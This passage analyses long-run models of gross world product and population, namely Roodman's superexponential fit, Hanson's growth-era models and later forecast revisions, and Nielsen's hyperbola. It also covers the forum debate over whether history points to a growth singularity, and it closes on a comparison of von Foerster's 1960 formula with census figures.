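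The model also allows for uneven spacing between observations, which matters because the first two GWP observations are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart. To check the method, Roodman simulated histories with a known B of 0.552 and tried to recover it. His estimates were centred on the true value with a standard deviation of 0.05, while estimates made with Kremer's method had a standard deviation of 0.136 and a slight upward bias. These simulations show that Roodman's method is more precise if history follows his equation, but they do not test whether history does.

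The random term is the least realistic part of the model. Roodman chose its form because it makes the equation solvable, and he warns that it may misstate how random economic history has been. With his preferred estimates, it implies a typical random swing of about 0.5% a year in 10,000 BCE and about 10% a year in 2019. In his data, annual GWP growth has stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% since 1950, so the model greatly overstates the volatility of the modern economy.

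### The preferred fit and the alternatives

Roodman prefers to fit the model to GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019, using one observation per decade after 1950, plus 2019. He estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. GWP reaches infinity by 2047 (standard error 8 years) in half of the futures simulated from 2019's level of about $74 trillion. Under this fit, the chance that GWP never reaches infinity is about 10^−69.

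That tiny probability assumes that the equation is right, and Roodman notes that his simulations leave out uncertainty about the model's structure. Within the model, the economy of 2019 is so large that only an extremely long run of bad luck could shrink it to a size at which growth stops. The probability doesn't measure how likely the equation is to break down, which is the main uncertainty for a forecaster.

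Roodman also fitted the model to three other versions of the series. The last column below shows how fast the world economy would have needed to grow in 2019 to reach infinity in the median year, calculated by applying the years-left formula in reverse.

| Data | B (standard error) | Median explosion year, from 2019 | Chance of never exploding, from the first date | Implied growth in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
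| From 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 | 97.8% | 4.7% |
| From 1 million BCE, decennial after 1950 | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 | 61% | 7.2% |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 | 15% | 4.3% |
| From 10,000 BCE, decennial after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 | effectively zero | 6.5% |

With the data from 10,000 BCE onwards, leaving out most of the annual figures after 1950 moves the median forecast from 2073 to 2047. None of Roodman's adjustments to the ancient data changes it as much. In principle the omission should be unnecessary, since the model allows for uneven spacing between data points. Roodman makes it because annual figures include booms and recessions that soon reverse. His equation cannot represent these reversals, so they lower the estimate of B. The concern is sensible, and both fits with annual data fail his statistical checks.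 But the omission removes some of the most accurate figures in the series and makes the forecast more dramatic.

Roodman used HYDE's margins of error to test how sensitive his results are to errors in the ancient estimates. He divided the GWP for 10,000 BCE by about 2.7 and made smaller reductions for later dates, down to about 1% for the most recent. This lowers B to 0.49 and moves the median year to 2050. Raising all the figures in the same way gives a B of 0.62 and a median of 2043. The results are close, but the test moves every ancient figure in the same direction, so the series keeps its general shape. The test does not cover errors that change when the acceleration took place, such as the gap between Kremer's and HYDE's figures for 5000 BCE.

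De Long's income figures make somewhat more difference. They end in 2000, so Roodman cut his own series off at the same year for comparison. The median explosion year was 2022 with De Long's figures and 2031 with Roodman's. The forecast also depends heavily on recent growth, since extending Roodman's series from 2000 to 2019 moved the median 16 years later, to 2047.

Roodman also applied the model to quantities other than GWP, although he considers it less suitable for them. For world population, he estimates a B of 0.56, about half of Kremer's estimates, and a median explosion year of 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. His population series runs to 2019, so it includes five decades of slowing growth. For GWP per person, he estimates a B of 1.7 and a median explosion year of 2028, but the fit is poor. When the fitted model starts from the income of 10,000 BCE, the typical simulated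 history explodes before 6600 BCE. Actual income per person hardly changed for millennia and then rose steeply, a pattern that is hard to reproduce with a single smooth rule.

A formal test strongly rejects exponential growth in favour of the superexponential model for GWP. However, the exponential model it rejects assumes a single growth rate for the past 12,000 years, which hardly anyone defends. The test does not compare Roodman's curve with a history of several exponential eras. His own checks also find that growth was faster than the model predicts in the nineteenth century and slower from 1960 on.

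### Why a million-year fit predicts failure

The fit to the full series, with annual data after 1950, gives a 97.8% chance that an economy starting from the gross world product of 1 million BCE never takes off. Only one of the 99 histories Roodman simulated from that date showed sustained growth.

The result comes from the balance between growth and loss. In this fit, δ is about −0.004% a year. At the estimated GWP of 1 million BCE, $50 million, the superexponential term adds only about 0.003% a year, so the economy shrinks slightly in an average year. Shrinking weakens the superexponential term, so the decline continues. The two terms balance at about $77 million. Above that size the economy tends to grow faster and faster, so an early population needs enough good luck to cross the threshold before it dwindles.

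The preferred fit places the threshold at about $70 million. GWP was already $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, when the fit begins, so take-off is almost certain.

Roodman considers two explanations for the million-year result. One is that humanity was lucky, in which case people who can look back on their history will always find that it went well, however unlikely that was. The other is that the model is missing something important, which he thinks is surely true. The second explanation is much more convincing. A Malthusian population has a stable size because, if it falls, each survivor has more land and food, and numbers recover. Roodman's equation has one variable and cannot represent this. Its only balance point is unstable, like a ball on top of a hill, so it cannot easily produce hundreds of thousands of years with very little change. It also applies the same parameters before and after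 humans developed language, which he dates to 40,000–50,000 years ago and regards as a turning point in how ideas spread.

The 97.8% estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data. Keeping only one observation per decade after 1950 lowers the estimated chance of never taking off to 61%, with a standard error of 51 percentage points. Observations from the past 70 years should not change the estimated prospects of early humans so much, and this is a good reason to distrust a single set of parameters for a million years.

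### What present growth implies

The years-left formula shows a tension between the preferred fit and recent growth. In Roodman's series, GWP grew by 2.9% in 2019 and by an average of about 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019. With B = 0.55, the formula gives 1 / (0.03 × 0.55), or about 61 years, at 3% growth, and about 49 years at 3.7%. Counting from 2019, the singularity would fall between about 2068 and 2080.

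The fitted median of 2047 is only 28 years after 2019 because the curve implies much faster growth for an economy of 2019's size than actually occurred. Entering the preferred estimates and 2019's GWP into the growth equation gives about 7% a year, roughly twice the actual rate. The forecast therefore assumes that growth either returns to the curve's rate very soon or makes up the shortfall later. If growth continued from its actual rate and rose with the size of the economy as B implies, GWP would reach infinity two or three decades after 2047.

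From 2010 to 2019, growth fell short of the curve by two or three percentage points a year, which left GWP a little over 20% below the level the curve would have predicted from 2010. The model's exaggerated random term makes this shortfall look unremarkable, as it would be if random swings of about 10% a year were normal. The world economy has been much steadier than that, so the shortfall is strong evidence that growth no longer follows the curve.

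The formula assumes that B is still 0.55, so it cannot show whether growth will speed up. A century of growth without acceleration would suggest that B is now close to zero, in which case the time left has no limit.

### How Roodman interprets the infinity

Roodman does not expect output to become infinite, in 2047 or ever. He follows the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who regard a singularity in a model as a sign that the model has left the range where it works and that some important change is coming. The task is then to find the factors missing from the equation that would matter as growth rises.

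The equation ignores delay by assuming that people reinvest output continuously and benefit instantly. This may be a fair approximation when growth is 1% a year, but not when it is 1% an hour. Allowing for delay would keep output finite, but it could still become enormous, and Roodman thinks AI is the most plausible way for that to happen. The model also fixes the shares of output that people invest, although they would presumably invest differently if the economy began to grow at an unprecedented rate.

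Natural resources could turn an explosion into a collapse. Roodman simulated an economy with technology, capital, population and skills, and added a stock of resources that renews itself by 0.1% a year but shrinks as production rises. Output accelerates until production uses up resources faster than they recover. The stock then plunges and output soon falls to zero. He hopes this is unrealistic, partly because people would respond to the shortage. He argues that an accelerating economy need not lead to infinite output, so it is a mistake to reject every model of acceleration because the simplest one does.

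Roodman concludes from this that the human economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that explosion and collapse are both possible. The historical data support explosion far more strongly than collapse. The preferred fit gives a probability of 10^−69 to all futures that never explode, including lasting collapse. The case for taking collapse seriously comes from the resource simulation, whose parameters he chose by hand, and from general arguments about pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The estimate of B does support a narrower form of instability. If growth rises with the size of the economy, a boost or setback also changes later growth, so its effects widen over time instead of fading.

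## History as a few growth eras

Hanson's growth eras allow for the long periods of steady growth that a single accelerating curve fits badly. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky calls Hanson's paper the main attempt he knows of to explore whether an even faster era might follow the current one.

Economists already used exponential growth to describe particular periods, and historians had long divided the past informally into hunting, farming and industry. But as far as Hanson knew, nobody had fitted a series of exponentials to the whole record. He used 54 estimates of world output since 2 million BCE, measured by the number of people each year's output could support at subsistence. Most come from De Long's series.

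For the time before 10,000 BCE, Hanson had only the two population figures he substituted for Deevey's. They imply that the population doubled about every 220,000 years between 2 million BCE and 750,000 BCE, and the rise to 4 million people by 10,000 BCE implies a doubling about every 250,000 years. These similar rates suggest steady growth, but they depend on the disputed figure for 750,000 BCE. If that figure were really 9.65 million, the population would have shrunk over the following 740,000 years.

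### How a small sector takes over

At any time, some activities grow much faster than the economy around them. Hanson argues that almost all of them slow down when they reach the limits of the wider economy. Very rarely, an activity changes the economy so thoroughly that the activity keeps its pace even after becoming the largest part, and overall growth rises to match.

Suppose an economy consists of an old sector that doubles every 900 years and a new one that doubles every 15 years. The new sector starts at a millionth the size of the old one, and neither affects the other.

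| Year | New sector's share of output | Growth of the whole economy per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.08% |
| 150 | 0.1% | 0.08% |
| 200 | 0.9% | 0.12% |
| 250 | 8% | 0.4% |
| 300 | 45% | 2.2% |
| 350 | 89% | 4.2% |
| 400 | 99% | 4.7% |

By year 200, the new sector has grown ten-thousandfold but adds only 0.04 percentage points to total growth, too little to detect in figures for a pre-modern economy. Its share of the economy then rises from 10% to 90% in about 97 years. The new sector grows by 4.7% a year throughout, so total growth can change abruptly without an abrupt cause.

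Hanson's first model extends this example from two sectors to four. He added four exponentials and chose their sizes and growth rates to minimise the squared errors in the logarithm of output. He reports an average error of 1.8%, against 10% for his best hyperbola. He attributes most of the remaining error to fluctuations that last 500 to 1,500 years.

Three of the four exponentials correspond to hunting, farming and industry. The other doubles every 58 years and dominates from 1730 to 1903. Hanson found it hard to interpret and concluded that it appeared only because a simple sum of exponentials cannot describe a transition as slow as the one to industry. A sum of only three exponentials fitted visibly much worse.

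### Sudden and gradual transitions

Hanson's second model lets each transition have its own degree of abruptness. If x is the output of the old era and y that of the new one, total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) form and often use it to describe how easily one input can replace another. The growth rate of the total is a weighted average of the growth rates of x and y, and the weight on the new era is

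y^a / (x^a + y^a)

When a is 1, this weight is the new era's share of output, and the model is the simple sum. When a is very large, the weight stays near 0 until y catches up with x and then jumps to 1, so growth changes almost at once. When a is close to 0, the weight moves so slowly that the transition lasts for many doublings of the new era.

In the two-sector example, the weight on the new sector takes 97 years to rise from 10% to 90% when a is 1. It takes about 40 years when a is 2.4, Hanson's estimate for the transition to farming, and about 1,030 years when a is 0.094, his estimate for the transition to industry. The estimates below come from the May 2000 version of his paper. Each era begins when its term becomes the largest.

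| Era | Doubling time, simple sum | Era begins, simple sum | Doubling time, CES | Era begins, CES | Value of a, CES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | – |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 2.4 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 | 0.094 |

Hanson prefers the CES model, which has an average error of 1.7% and the same number of free parameters as the sum. Its total squared error is 8.5% smaller than the sum's, a trivial gain given the uncertainty in the ancient figures. A better reason to prefer it is that it fits the data without the unexplained 58-year era.

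Values of a above 1 mean the new era mainly replaces the old one, and Hanson finds this plausible for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour. Values below 1 mean the two support each other, as when better farming released workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

With these parameters, the weight on the farming era takes about 2,400 years to rise from 10% to 90%. The weight on the industrial era takes about 430 years, with a midpoint in 2020. The implied growth rate is 1.1% a year in 1800, 2.6% in 1900, 5.1% in 2000 and 8% in 2100, eventually approaching 11.6%. World growth since 2000 has been slower than this. The 6.3-year doubling time therefore describes an era that has not fully arrived, and Hanson inferred it from how growth had accelerated so far.

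In the CES model, industry is also hard to interpret as a small sector that grew unnoticed. Hanson acknowledges that a midpoint in 2020 means counting much of today's non-farming economy as part of the old era. The problem is worse for earlier dates. If the industrial component doubled every 6.3 years and caught up with the old one only in 2020, it was about 2^50 times smaller in 1700. World output then could support roughly a billion people at subsistence, so the industrial component would have been less than a millionth of one person's output. The CES formula can describe a slow transition, but its components here cannot be real sectors.

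Hanson looked for an activity that was already growing at the industrial era's pace before the economy was, and his best candidate is science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. Counts of important discoveries doubled every 20 years, and the number of engineers in the United States every 10 years. He thinks this points "only weakly" to organised science as the source of industrial growth. His caution is sensible, because many activities grow fast from a small start, and it is easy to pick out the right one after the transition.

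### From past eras to the next one

To forecast the next era, Hanson assumes that the next transition will resemble past ones in how much growth speeds up and in how much the economy grows beforehand. He then treats the values from each past transition as samples for the next one.

In the CES model, the doubling time fell from 224,000 years to 909 with farming, making growth 246 times faster, and then to 6.3 years with industry, making it another 144 times faster. Hanson takes a third ratio from evolution. The size of the largest animal brains doubled about every 34 million years for 550 million years, so the human population in the hunting era grew about 150 times faster than brains had. Dividing 6.3 years by each ratio gives his estimates of the next era's doubling time, which range from 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

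The simple sum gives much less dramatic results. It starts from a doubling time of 15 years and contains two smaller speed-ups around the Industrial Revolution. The same procedure gives doubling times of about 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. The longest of these corresponds to growth of 19% a year, which is too slow to count as explosive by Davidson's definition. The choice of model therefore greatly affects the forecast, even though both models fit the past almost equally well.

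The projected date of the next transition depends on which earlier period is used as a guide. In the CES model, hunting accounted for 8.9 doublings of world output and farming for 7.6, while industry had already accounted for more than 9.2. If the industrial era had lasted only as many doublings as farming, the next transition would have come in 1976, and if it had lasted only as many as hunting, in 1996. Animal brains went through 16 doublings, and the same number for industry would put the transition in 2072.

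Hanson also tried counting the doublings of each era's own component only while that component was the largest. For industry this count starts in 2020, so 7.6 doublings of 6.3 years take about 48 years. This gives dates of 2067 and 2075, or 2120 with brain growth as the guide. Changing the count moves the transition from overdue to at least half a century away, even though the data and fitted parameters are the same.

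As a check, Hanson refitted both models using only data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold growth in his series. The CES model predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it placed the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020. It estimated an industrial doubling time of 6.4 years, almost the same as with the full data. Hanson concluded that the models are better at estimating growth rates than dates. The similar doubling times are some evidence that the estimate does not depend on the last few decades of data, but they do not test the forecast of another era.

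### Later versions of the forecast

Hanson has changed the details of the forecast several times. He announced the idea on a mailing list in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), suggesting that the economy might move to a doubling time of between one month and four years within about 50 years. In May 2000 he wrote that, if one accepts his assumptions, it "seems hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change would probably come within a century. In his December 2000 revision of the paper, he summarised the pattern more loosely, saying that each era multiplied output by a few hundred and grew a hundred times faster than the one before. In the new abstract he said only that the pattern "weakly suggests" another era, but he gave its doubling time in days instead of weeks.

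His 2004 essay "The Next Really Big Enormous Thing" describes how a transition as gradual as the industrial one might look. In its scenario, growth is 6% a year in 2039 and 2040, and in 2041 it rises by no more than a normal fluctuation. It then reaches 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. People who waited for clear evidence in the growth figures would have only two or three years to prepare.

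Hanson thinks machines able to do nearly all human work are the most likely cause. Space colonisation or new energy sources would matter less, because people spend only a small part of their income on land and energy, while about 70% of world income pays for labour. In *Robin Hanson*, Finney (2004) asked how the essay fitted with Hanson's earlier argument that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even very broadly useful technologies, such as the computer. Part of the answer may be that the computer mostly helped workers rather than replacing them. But Hanson doesn't explain in the essay how factories, power supplies and institutions could adjust within a few years.

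Hanson gave a shorter account in *Reality and Fantasy in Economic Revolutions* (Cato Unbound, 2006) and a longer one in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). He opens the longer one by saying that he expects a change more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He wrote on his blog that this was too bold, and that his last draft had said only that such a change "may" come.

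| Version | When the next era might begin | New doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 1998 | within about 50 years | one month to four years |
| Hanson, May 2000, CES model | within a century | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| Finney, 2004, reproducing Hanson's essay | within about 70 years | 7 to 16 days |
| Cato Unbound, 2006 | this century | one or two weeks |
| IEEE Spectrum, 2008 | already overdue, or around 2075 | one week to one month |

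The last two versions contain an inconsistency. Both say that the world economy doubles every 15 years, and the 2008 article predicts that growth will become 60 to 250 times faster. Together, these figures imply a doubling time of between three weeks and three months. The forecast of a week to a month requires starting from the CES model's 6.3-year doubling time, which neither article mentions. The forecast therefore assumes that the growth rate first more than doubles, though readers would naturally take it as an extension of observed growth.

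The 2006 article also argues that the next transition should take less than 15 years, because each past transition took less time than the previous era's doubling time. But this pattern follows almost automatically from adding a fast-growing sector to a slow-growing one. In the two-sector example, the new sector's share rises from 10% to 90% in a little over six of its own doublings. If the new sector grows a hundred times faster than the old one, this rise takes about 6% of the old sector's doubling time.

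In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson expects that within a century or so the economy will shift, in less than five years, to doubling every month or faster. He also proposes testing his model against the past. If the shift to farming was about as smooth as the shift to industry, growth should have sped up gradually between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, with no separate revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He cites stone-pointed spears found to be 200,000 years older than archaeologists had expected, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites.

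These finds are evidence that some modern skills developed gradually, but they do not measure how fast population or output grew. The test also fits poorly with Hanson's own estimates, because in the CES model the sharp transition was the change to farming, which took a few thousand years rather than nearly a hundred thousand.

### How much two transitions can support

The record of human output contains only two transitions between Hanson's eras. Hanson called his estimate of the next doubling time "remarkably precise" because the past speed-ups were so similar, but two similar values can easily occur by chance. If the logarithms of the speed-ups follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread, the past speed-ups of 246 and 144 give a 95% prediction range for the next doubling time of under an hour to about 12 years, and a 12-year doubling time would mean slower growth than in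 the industrial era.

Including the change from brain growth to hunting narrows the range to between three days and eight weeks. Most of the apparent precision therefore depends on treating the size of the largest animal brains as comparable to economic output, and Hanson says the comparison is not direct. His 2004 essay also includes the earlier expansion of the universe, in which distances between galaxies double about every ten billion years. This adds another speed-up of the right size, but the universe has barely completed one doubling, while the later eras had seven or more.

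How much farming sped up growth also depends heavily on when the hunting era began. If the founding population of 10,000 lived 200,000 years ago instead of two million, it would have doubled about every 22,000 years, and farming would have sped up growth about 24-fold instead of 246-fold. Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, starts his preferred series in 10,000 BCE partly because earlier numbers are "especially conjectural".

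Hanson also identified the eras after the fact. He chose the number of exponentials by how well they fitted the data, then named the eras. In his 2004 essay he argues that language, fire and writing did not start new eras because they left the growth rate unchanged. The data cannot show this for language or fire, because only three population figures cover nearly two million years. A speed-up that began with language 50,000 years ago would not show up in them.

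### Where an endless series would lead

Although growth is exponential within each era, output would reach infinity on a definite date if the series of eras never ended. Suppose each era lasts nine doublings and grows 150 times faster than the one before. An industrial era that doubles every 6.3 years would last about 57 years, the next era about four and a half months, the one after that 22 hours, and the next about nine minutes. All the eras after the industrial one would together last about 139 days.

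Hanson considers an infinite series of growth eras quite unreasonable and asks only whether one more might follow. Even a relatively slow new era, with a doubling time of two years, would last only 40 years if it went through 20 doublings, which is more doublings than any era so far. He thinks the economy would then reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades at most.

Over several eras, Hanson's steps accelerate at nearly the same rate as a hyperbola, which links them to a finite-time singularity. In his CES model, output doubled 8.9 times in the hunting era before the growth rate doubled 7.9 times, and 7.6 times in the farming era before the growth rate doubled 7.2 times. The growth rate therefore scaled with output to a power of about 0.9, close to von Foerster's exponent of 1 for population.

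## Smooth curve or abrupt steps: the tests and the record

Hanson's eras and Roodman's curve both stay close to the world data for most of the past 12,000 years, so looking at the graphs isn't enough to tell which describes history better. The most detailed argument about how to choose between them took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argued that almost nothing in the data shows that the Industrial Revolution continued an older acceleration. Roodman and the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments.

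### What a fair test requires

Roodman set out the basic problem with a simple equation. Suppose that population in year t is

y = f(t) + e

where f is the curve and e is the error. If the model places no limits on e, any curve fits any data, because the error absorbs whatever the curve misses. Roodman's example is a curve shaped like the Manhattan skyline. A model becomes testable only when it specifies how large the errors usually are and how they behave. One can then calculate how probable the actual figures are under each model. Roodman's model does this. Hanson reports only an average error, so nobody can work out how unlikely a century of unexpectedly slow growth would be if his eras were real.

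A fair test also has to penalise extra parameters, since they improve a model's fit even when the model is wrong. Hanson's sum of four exponentials has eight parameters (a size and a growth rate for each era), while a hyperbola needs only a scale, an exponent and an end date. Christiano justified the penalty by arguing that someone who thinks eras and smooth curves equally likely must spread their belief in eras over every possible combination of dates and rates, so each combination starts with very little probability.

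If a model has the right shape, the data should fall above and below its curve at random. A long run on one side suggests the shape is wrong. An S-curve that levels off in 1950, for example, would be too low for every later population figure. Such runs also mean the series contains less evidence than the number of data points suggests, because ten annual figures from one boom are closer to one observation than to ten. Both Roodman's and Hanson's models have such runs. Growth was faster than Roodman's curve in the nineteenth century and slower after 1960, and the errors in Hanson's model come in swings that last for centuries.

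Finally, the model should predict data it was not fitted to. This matters especially here because a positive scale exponent is not enough to show smooth acceleration. An economy might grow by 0.1% a year until 1800 and by 3% afterwards, for reasons unrelated to its size. It would be larger after 1800 than before, so a regression of growth on size would give a positive B. Garfinkel made this objection to Kremer's regressions, which he thought showed only that population growth had increased. Roodman found that too harsh, since Kremer had also checked whether his errors were independent, and a single step would leave a pattern in them. Garfinkel answered that he had meant only the regressions, but he remained suspicious of extrapolating from them. He argued that when growth has recently risen, a hyperbola will often be the simplest acceptable fit, even though a one-off change is the more common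 explanation.

### When a model fits better than the data deserve

By these standards, Hanson's comparison of his models is weaker than it looks. The four exponentials have an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola. But HYDE gives an uncertainty in world population of 25% for 1700 and 75% for 1 CE, so the exponentials' average error is much smaller than the likely error in the published estimates they were fitted to.

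The Bayesian information criterion, a common penalty for complexity, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. It adds the natural logarithm of the number of observations for each extra parameter, so with 54 observations, five extra parameters add about 20 points. The benefit of the extra parameters is the reduction in squared error divided by the variance of the measurement error. If we treat the average errors as typical, the benefit depends on the accuracy of the data as follows.

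| Typical error in the data | Benefit of the four exponentials | Cost of five extra parameters | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 209 | 20 | exponentials |
| 10% | 52 | 20 | exponentials |
| 25% | 8 | 20 | hyperbola |

The two models tie when the typical error is about 16%. This calculation treats all the figures as equally uncertain and their errors as independent, but recent estimates are much more reliable than ancient ones, and neighbouring ancient estimates often share a mistake. The result shows that the ranking of the models depends on the size of the error, which nobody knows, but it does not support the hyperbola.

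A good-looking fit can mislead in the other direction too. Nielsen (2016), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, used a simple way of recognising a hyperbola with B = 1. If size follows such a curve, one divided by size falls in a straight line. He plotted the reciprocal of Maddison's GWP estimates, in billions of 1990 dollars, and fitted

1/GWP = 0.01684 − 0.000008539 × year

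The line reaches zero in 1972, when GWP would be infinite. Nielsen found that it fits from 1000 to 1955, after which growth was slower than the line implies. Since he saw no bend around 1800, he concluded that the Industrial Revolution had not changed the path of economic growth. He was arguing against the economist Oded Galor, whose theory describes a sudden take-off from stagnation.

Nielsen is right that the sharp bend on an ordinary graph is no evidence of a take-off, because a hyperbola has one too. His own graph plots reciprocals, however, which obscures the industrial period by squeezing large values into a thin strip above zero. His algebra showing that reciprocals magnify deviations when the economy is small also implies that they shrink deviations when it is large. In 1913 his straight line gives GWP of about $2.0 trillion, while Maddison's estimate is about $2.7 trillion. That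 gap of more than a third takes up less than 2% of the line's height in the year 1000. Between 1820 and 1913, output grew by about 1.5% a year in Maddison's figures and by 1.0% on the line, so the data contain a speed-up that is absent from the line.

The early part of the line rests on little evidence. Maddison has no world figures between 1 and 1000 CE or between 1000 and 1500, and the estimate for 1 CE is 77% away from the fitted curve.

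Nielsen's regional fits create a further difficulty. His hyperbola for the former Soviet Union reaches infinity in 1897, the one for Eastern Europe in 1915 and the one for Western Europe in 1929. A world total that includes these regions can't follow its own hyperbola up to 1972 if they follow theirs. He found that all three regions had dropped below their curves by about 1910, whereas the world total stayed on its curve until 1955. The world total's close fit to a hyperbola must therefore come partly from regional changes that happened to cancel out. In Africa, Nielsen did find an abrupt change, around 1820, from one hyperbola to another whose slope was about four times as steep. He attributed it to colonisation.

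Graphs of growth against size raise a similar problem. AI Impacts, a research group that studies questions relevant to forecasting AI, reports in *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) that the Industrial Revolution falls almost exactly on the trend in a log-log plot of doubling time against GWP. The group calls this analysis "very crude" and takes no considered view. The averages of Hanson's eras also lie near a sloping line on such a plot, because each era had a larger economy and faster growth than the last.

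### Did growth accelerate before 1700?

Garfinkel fitted the superexponential equation only to population estimates up to 1700, before industrialization. He reasoned that every theory has to explain why growth rose after 1700, but only a theory like Kremer's predicts that it had already been rising for thousands of years. The confidence interval for the exponent ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, so the data do not rule out a constant growth rate from the beginning of farming to 1700.

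They also rule out little else. Population grew about 150-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1700. With an exponent of 0.5, the growth rate would have risen about twelvefold over that time, and with −0.2 it would have fallen by more than 60%. The interval excludes Kremer's estimates of 1 or more and lies just below Roodman's 0.56 for population. Garfinkel gave the result little weight because the data are so poor and because he had assumed ordinary normal errors instead of shocks that affect later growth.

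Christiano thought the regression was a bad way to approach the question, since it is very sensitive to noise between neighbouring dates. He preferred to compare long periods. If population grew fivefold between 1 and 1700 CE, and had grown at the same rate since 10,000 BCE, it would have increased about 13,000-fold before 1 CE:

5^(10,000 / 1,700) ≈ 13,000

Christiano argued that the estimates, bad as they are, cannot be that wrong. With about 170 million people in 1 CE, 13,000-fold growth would mean a world population of only 13,000 in 10,000 BCE, when people had already settled every continent except Antarctica. Growth must have sped up at some point in between.

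His example overstates the acceleration, because fivefold growth is more than the usual sources give. In the atlas, population rises from about 170 million to 610 million, or 3.6-fold. At the same rate, it would have grown nearly 2,000-fold over the ten millennia before 1 CE. In HYDE it rises about 2.6-fold, which implies less than 300-fold growth over the same ten millennia. Estimates of actual growth in that period are around 40-fold and 50-fold. Growth therefore accelerates in both datasets, but much less in HYDE.

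The apparent speed-up after 1 CE disappears with a fairly small change to the population estimate for that year. A population that grew at a constant rate from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 610 million in 1700 would have passed about 290 million in 1 CE. Published estimates for 1 CE range from 170 to 330 million, and HYDE's compilers allow for as many as 406 million. So a constant rate for the whole period before 1700 is compatible with the evidence, although it requires a figure near the top of the published range. Christiano conceded that the apparent speed-up is sensitive to an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population for 1 CE, and said he was provisionally inclined to accept Garfinkel's view of the data. He thought this removed one piece of evidence for smooth acceleration but was not evidence against it.

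The regional radiocarbon counts did not resolve the disagreement. Garfinkel saw several separate surges in them around the start of intensive farming. Christiano objected that each region needed a different pair of exponentials with a different turning point. He had fitted curves to simulated histories that followed a single, random growth rule, and those histories often looked like two eras joined. He also asked whether "intensive agriculture" had a definition apart from the surge it was supposed to explain. Garfinkel wasn't sure that it did, and he estimated about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data provide almost no evidence on this question.

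### Whether the rise after 1500 was a break

The figures since 1500 are better, and growth in them clearly accelerates. Christiano took this as evidence for the smooth curve, since three exponentials fit this period very poorly. He added that the idea of separate revolutions comes from the same sort of historical guesswork that Garfinkel refused to accept as data. Garfinkel replied that a transition spread over several centuries would also look like acceleration, especially in a world total. Maize and potatoes also spread from the Americas to the rest of the world in the sixteenth century, which probably raised population independently of any long-run rule.

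Garfinkel's reply is a convincing defence, but a hypothesis that lets the transition take any shape over three or four centuries makes very few predictions. The alternative to the hyperbola that he found most likely predicts even less. It holds that growth in each earlier era was messy and hard to characterise, but stayed under a rough ceiling. That may well be true, but it is too vague to test against Roodman's curve, which gives a probability for every outcome.

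Garfinkel's case for a break rested more on how economies worked. Before industry, nearly all energy came from plants, animals, wind and water, most people farmed, and organised research hardly existed. Christiano answered that a long list of causes makes an abrupt change less likely, because causes that change independently produce gradual growth. Garfinkel thought the causes were linked and had changed within the same few centuries. He summarised the economic historian Robert Allen's account, in which trade raised English wages, and high wages together with cheap coal made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines. World totals can't test an account like this, because it concerns one country.

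Roodman agreed with most of what Christiano wrote but criticised the hypothesis that Garfinkel tested. Garfinkel had defined hyperbolic growth as growth roughly proportional to the size of the economy, which means B = 1. But the important question for the future is whether B is above 0, because any positive value leads to a singularity if the curve continues. Garfinkel accepted this, and said that for his own claim to hold, an estimate of B from accurate data for 5000 BCE to 1700, with a realistic model of noise, should not be significantly below 0.5.

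Roodman also came closest in the exchange to testing a model on new data. He fitted his model to GWP from 10,000 BCE to 1700 and used it to predict GWP in 1820. Actual output was higher than predicted, with a p value of about 0.1, meaning that a result that extreme would occur about one time in ten if the model were right. Roodman took this as a sign that the bursts of growth in the record are more than noise around a smooth curve. He called it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, which may all be in the past.

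A p value of 0.1 is weak evidence, since researchers usually require 0.05 or less, and it comes from a single prediction. The period is also a little early to show the effect of industrialisation. Most of the rise in world output between 1700 and 1820 came from population growth, much of it in China, and Garfinkel notes that coal hardly mattered before the nineteenth century. The excess in 1820 therefore suggests that the curve missed something in the eighteenth century, but not necessarily industrialisation.

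How to weigh the different periods also remained in dispute. If accelerations tend to come after a certain number of doublings, recent centuries contain most of the evidence, because about eight of the fifteen and a half doublings of GWP since 10,000 BCE have come since 1500. If accelerations are equally likely in any year, the 11,500 years before 1500 count for far more. Another commenter in the thread suggested that the choice between doublings and years was the real difference between Christiano and Garfinkel. The smooth view measures time in doublings, which is awkward for it because a long slowdown at the end of the series, when doublings come quickly, is then much stronger evidence against acceleration than an equally long one in antiquity.

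### Von Foerster's curve against the census

The forecasts themselves provide tests that need no ancient data. Von Foerster and colleagues published their population curve in 1960 as

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The table compares it with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
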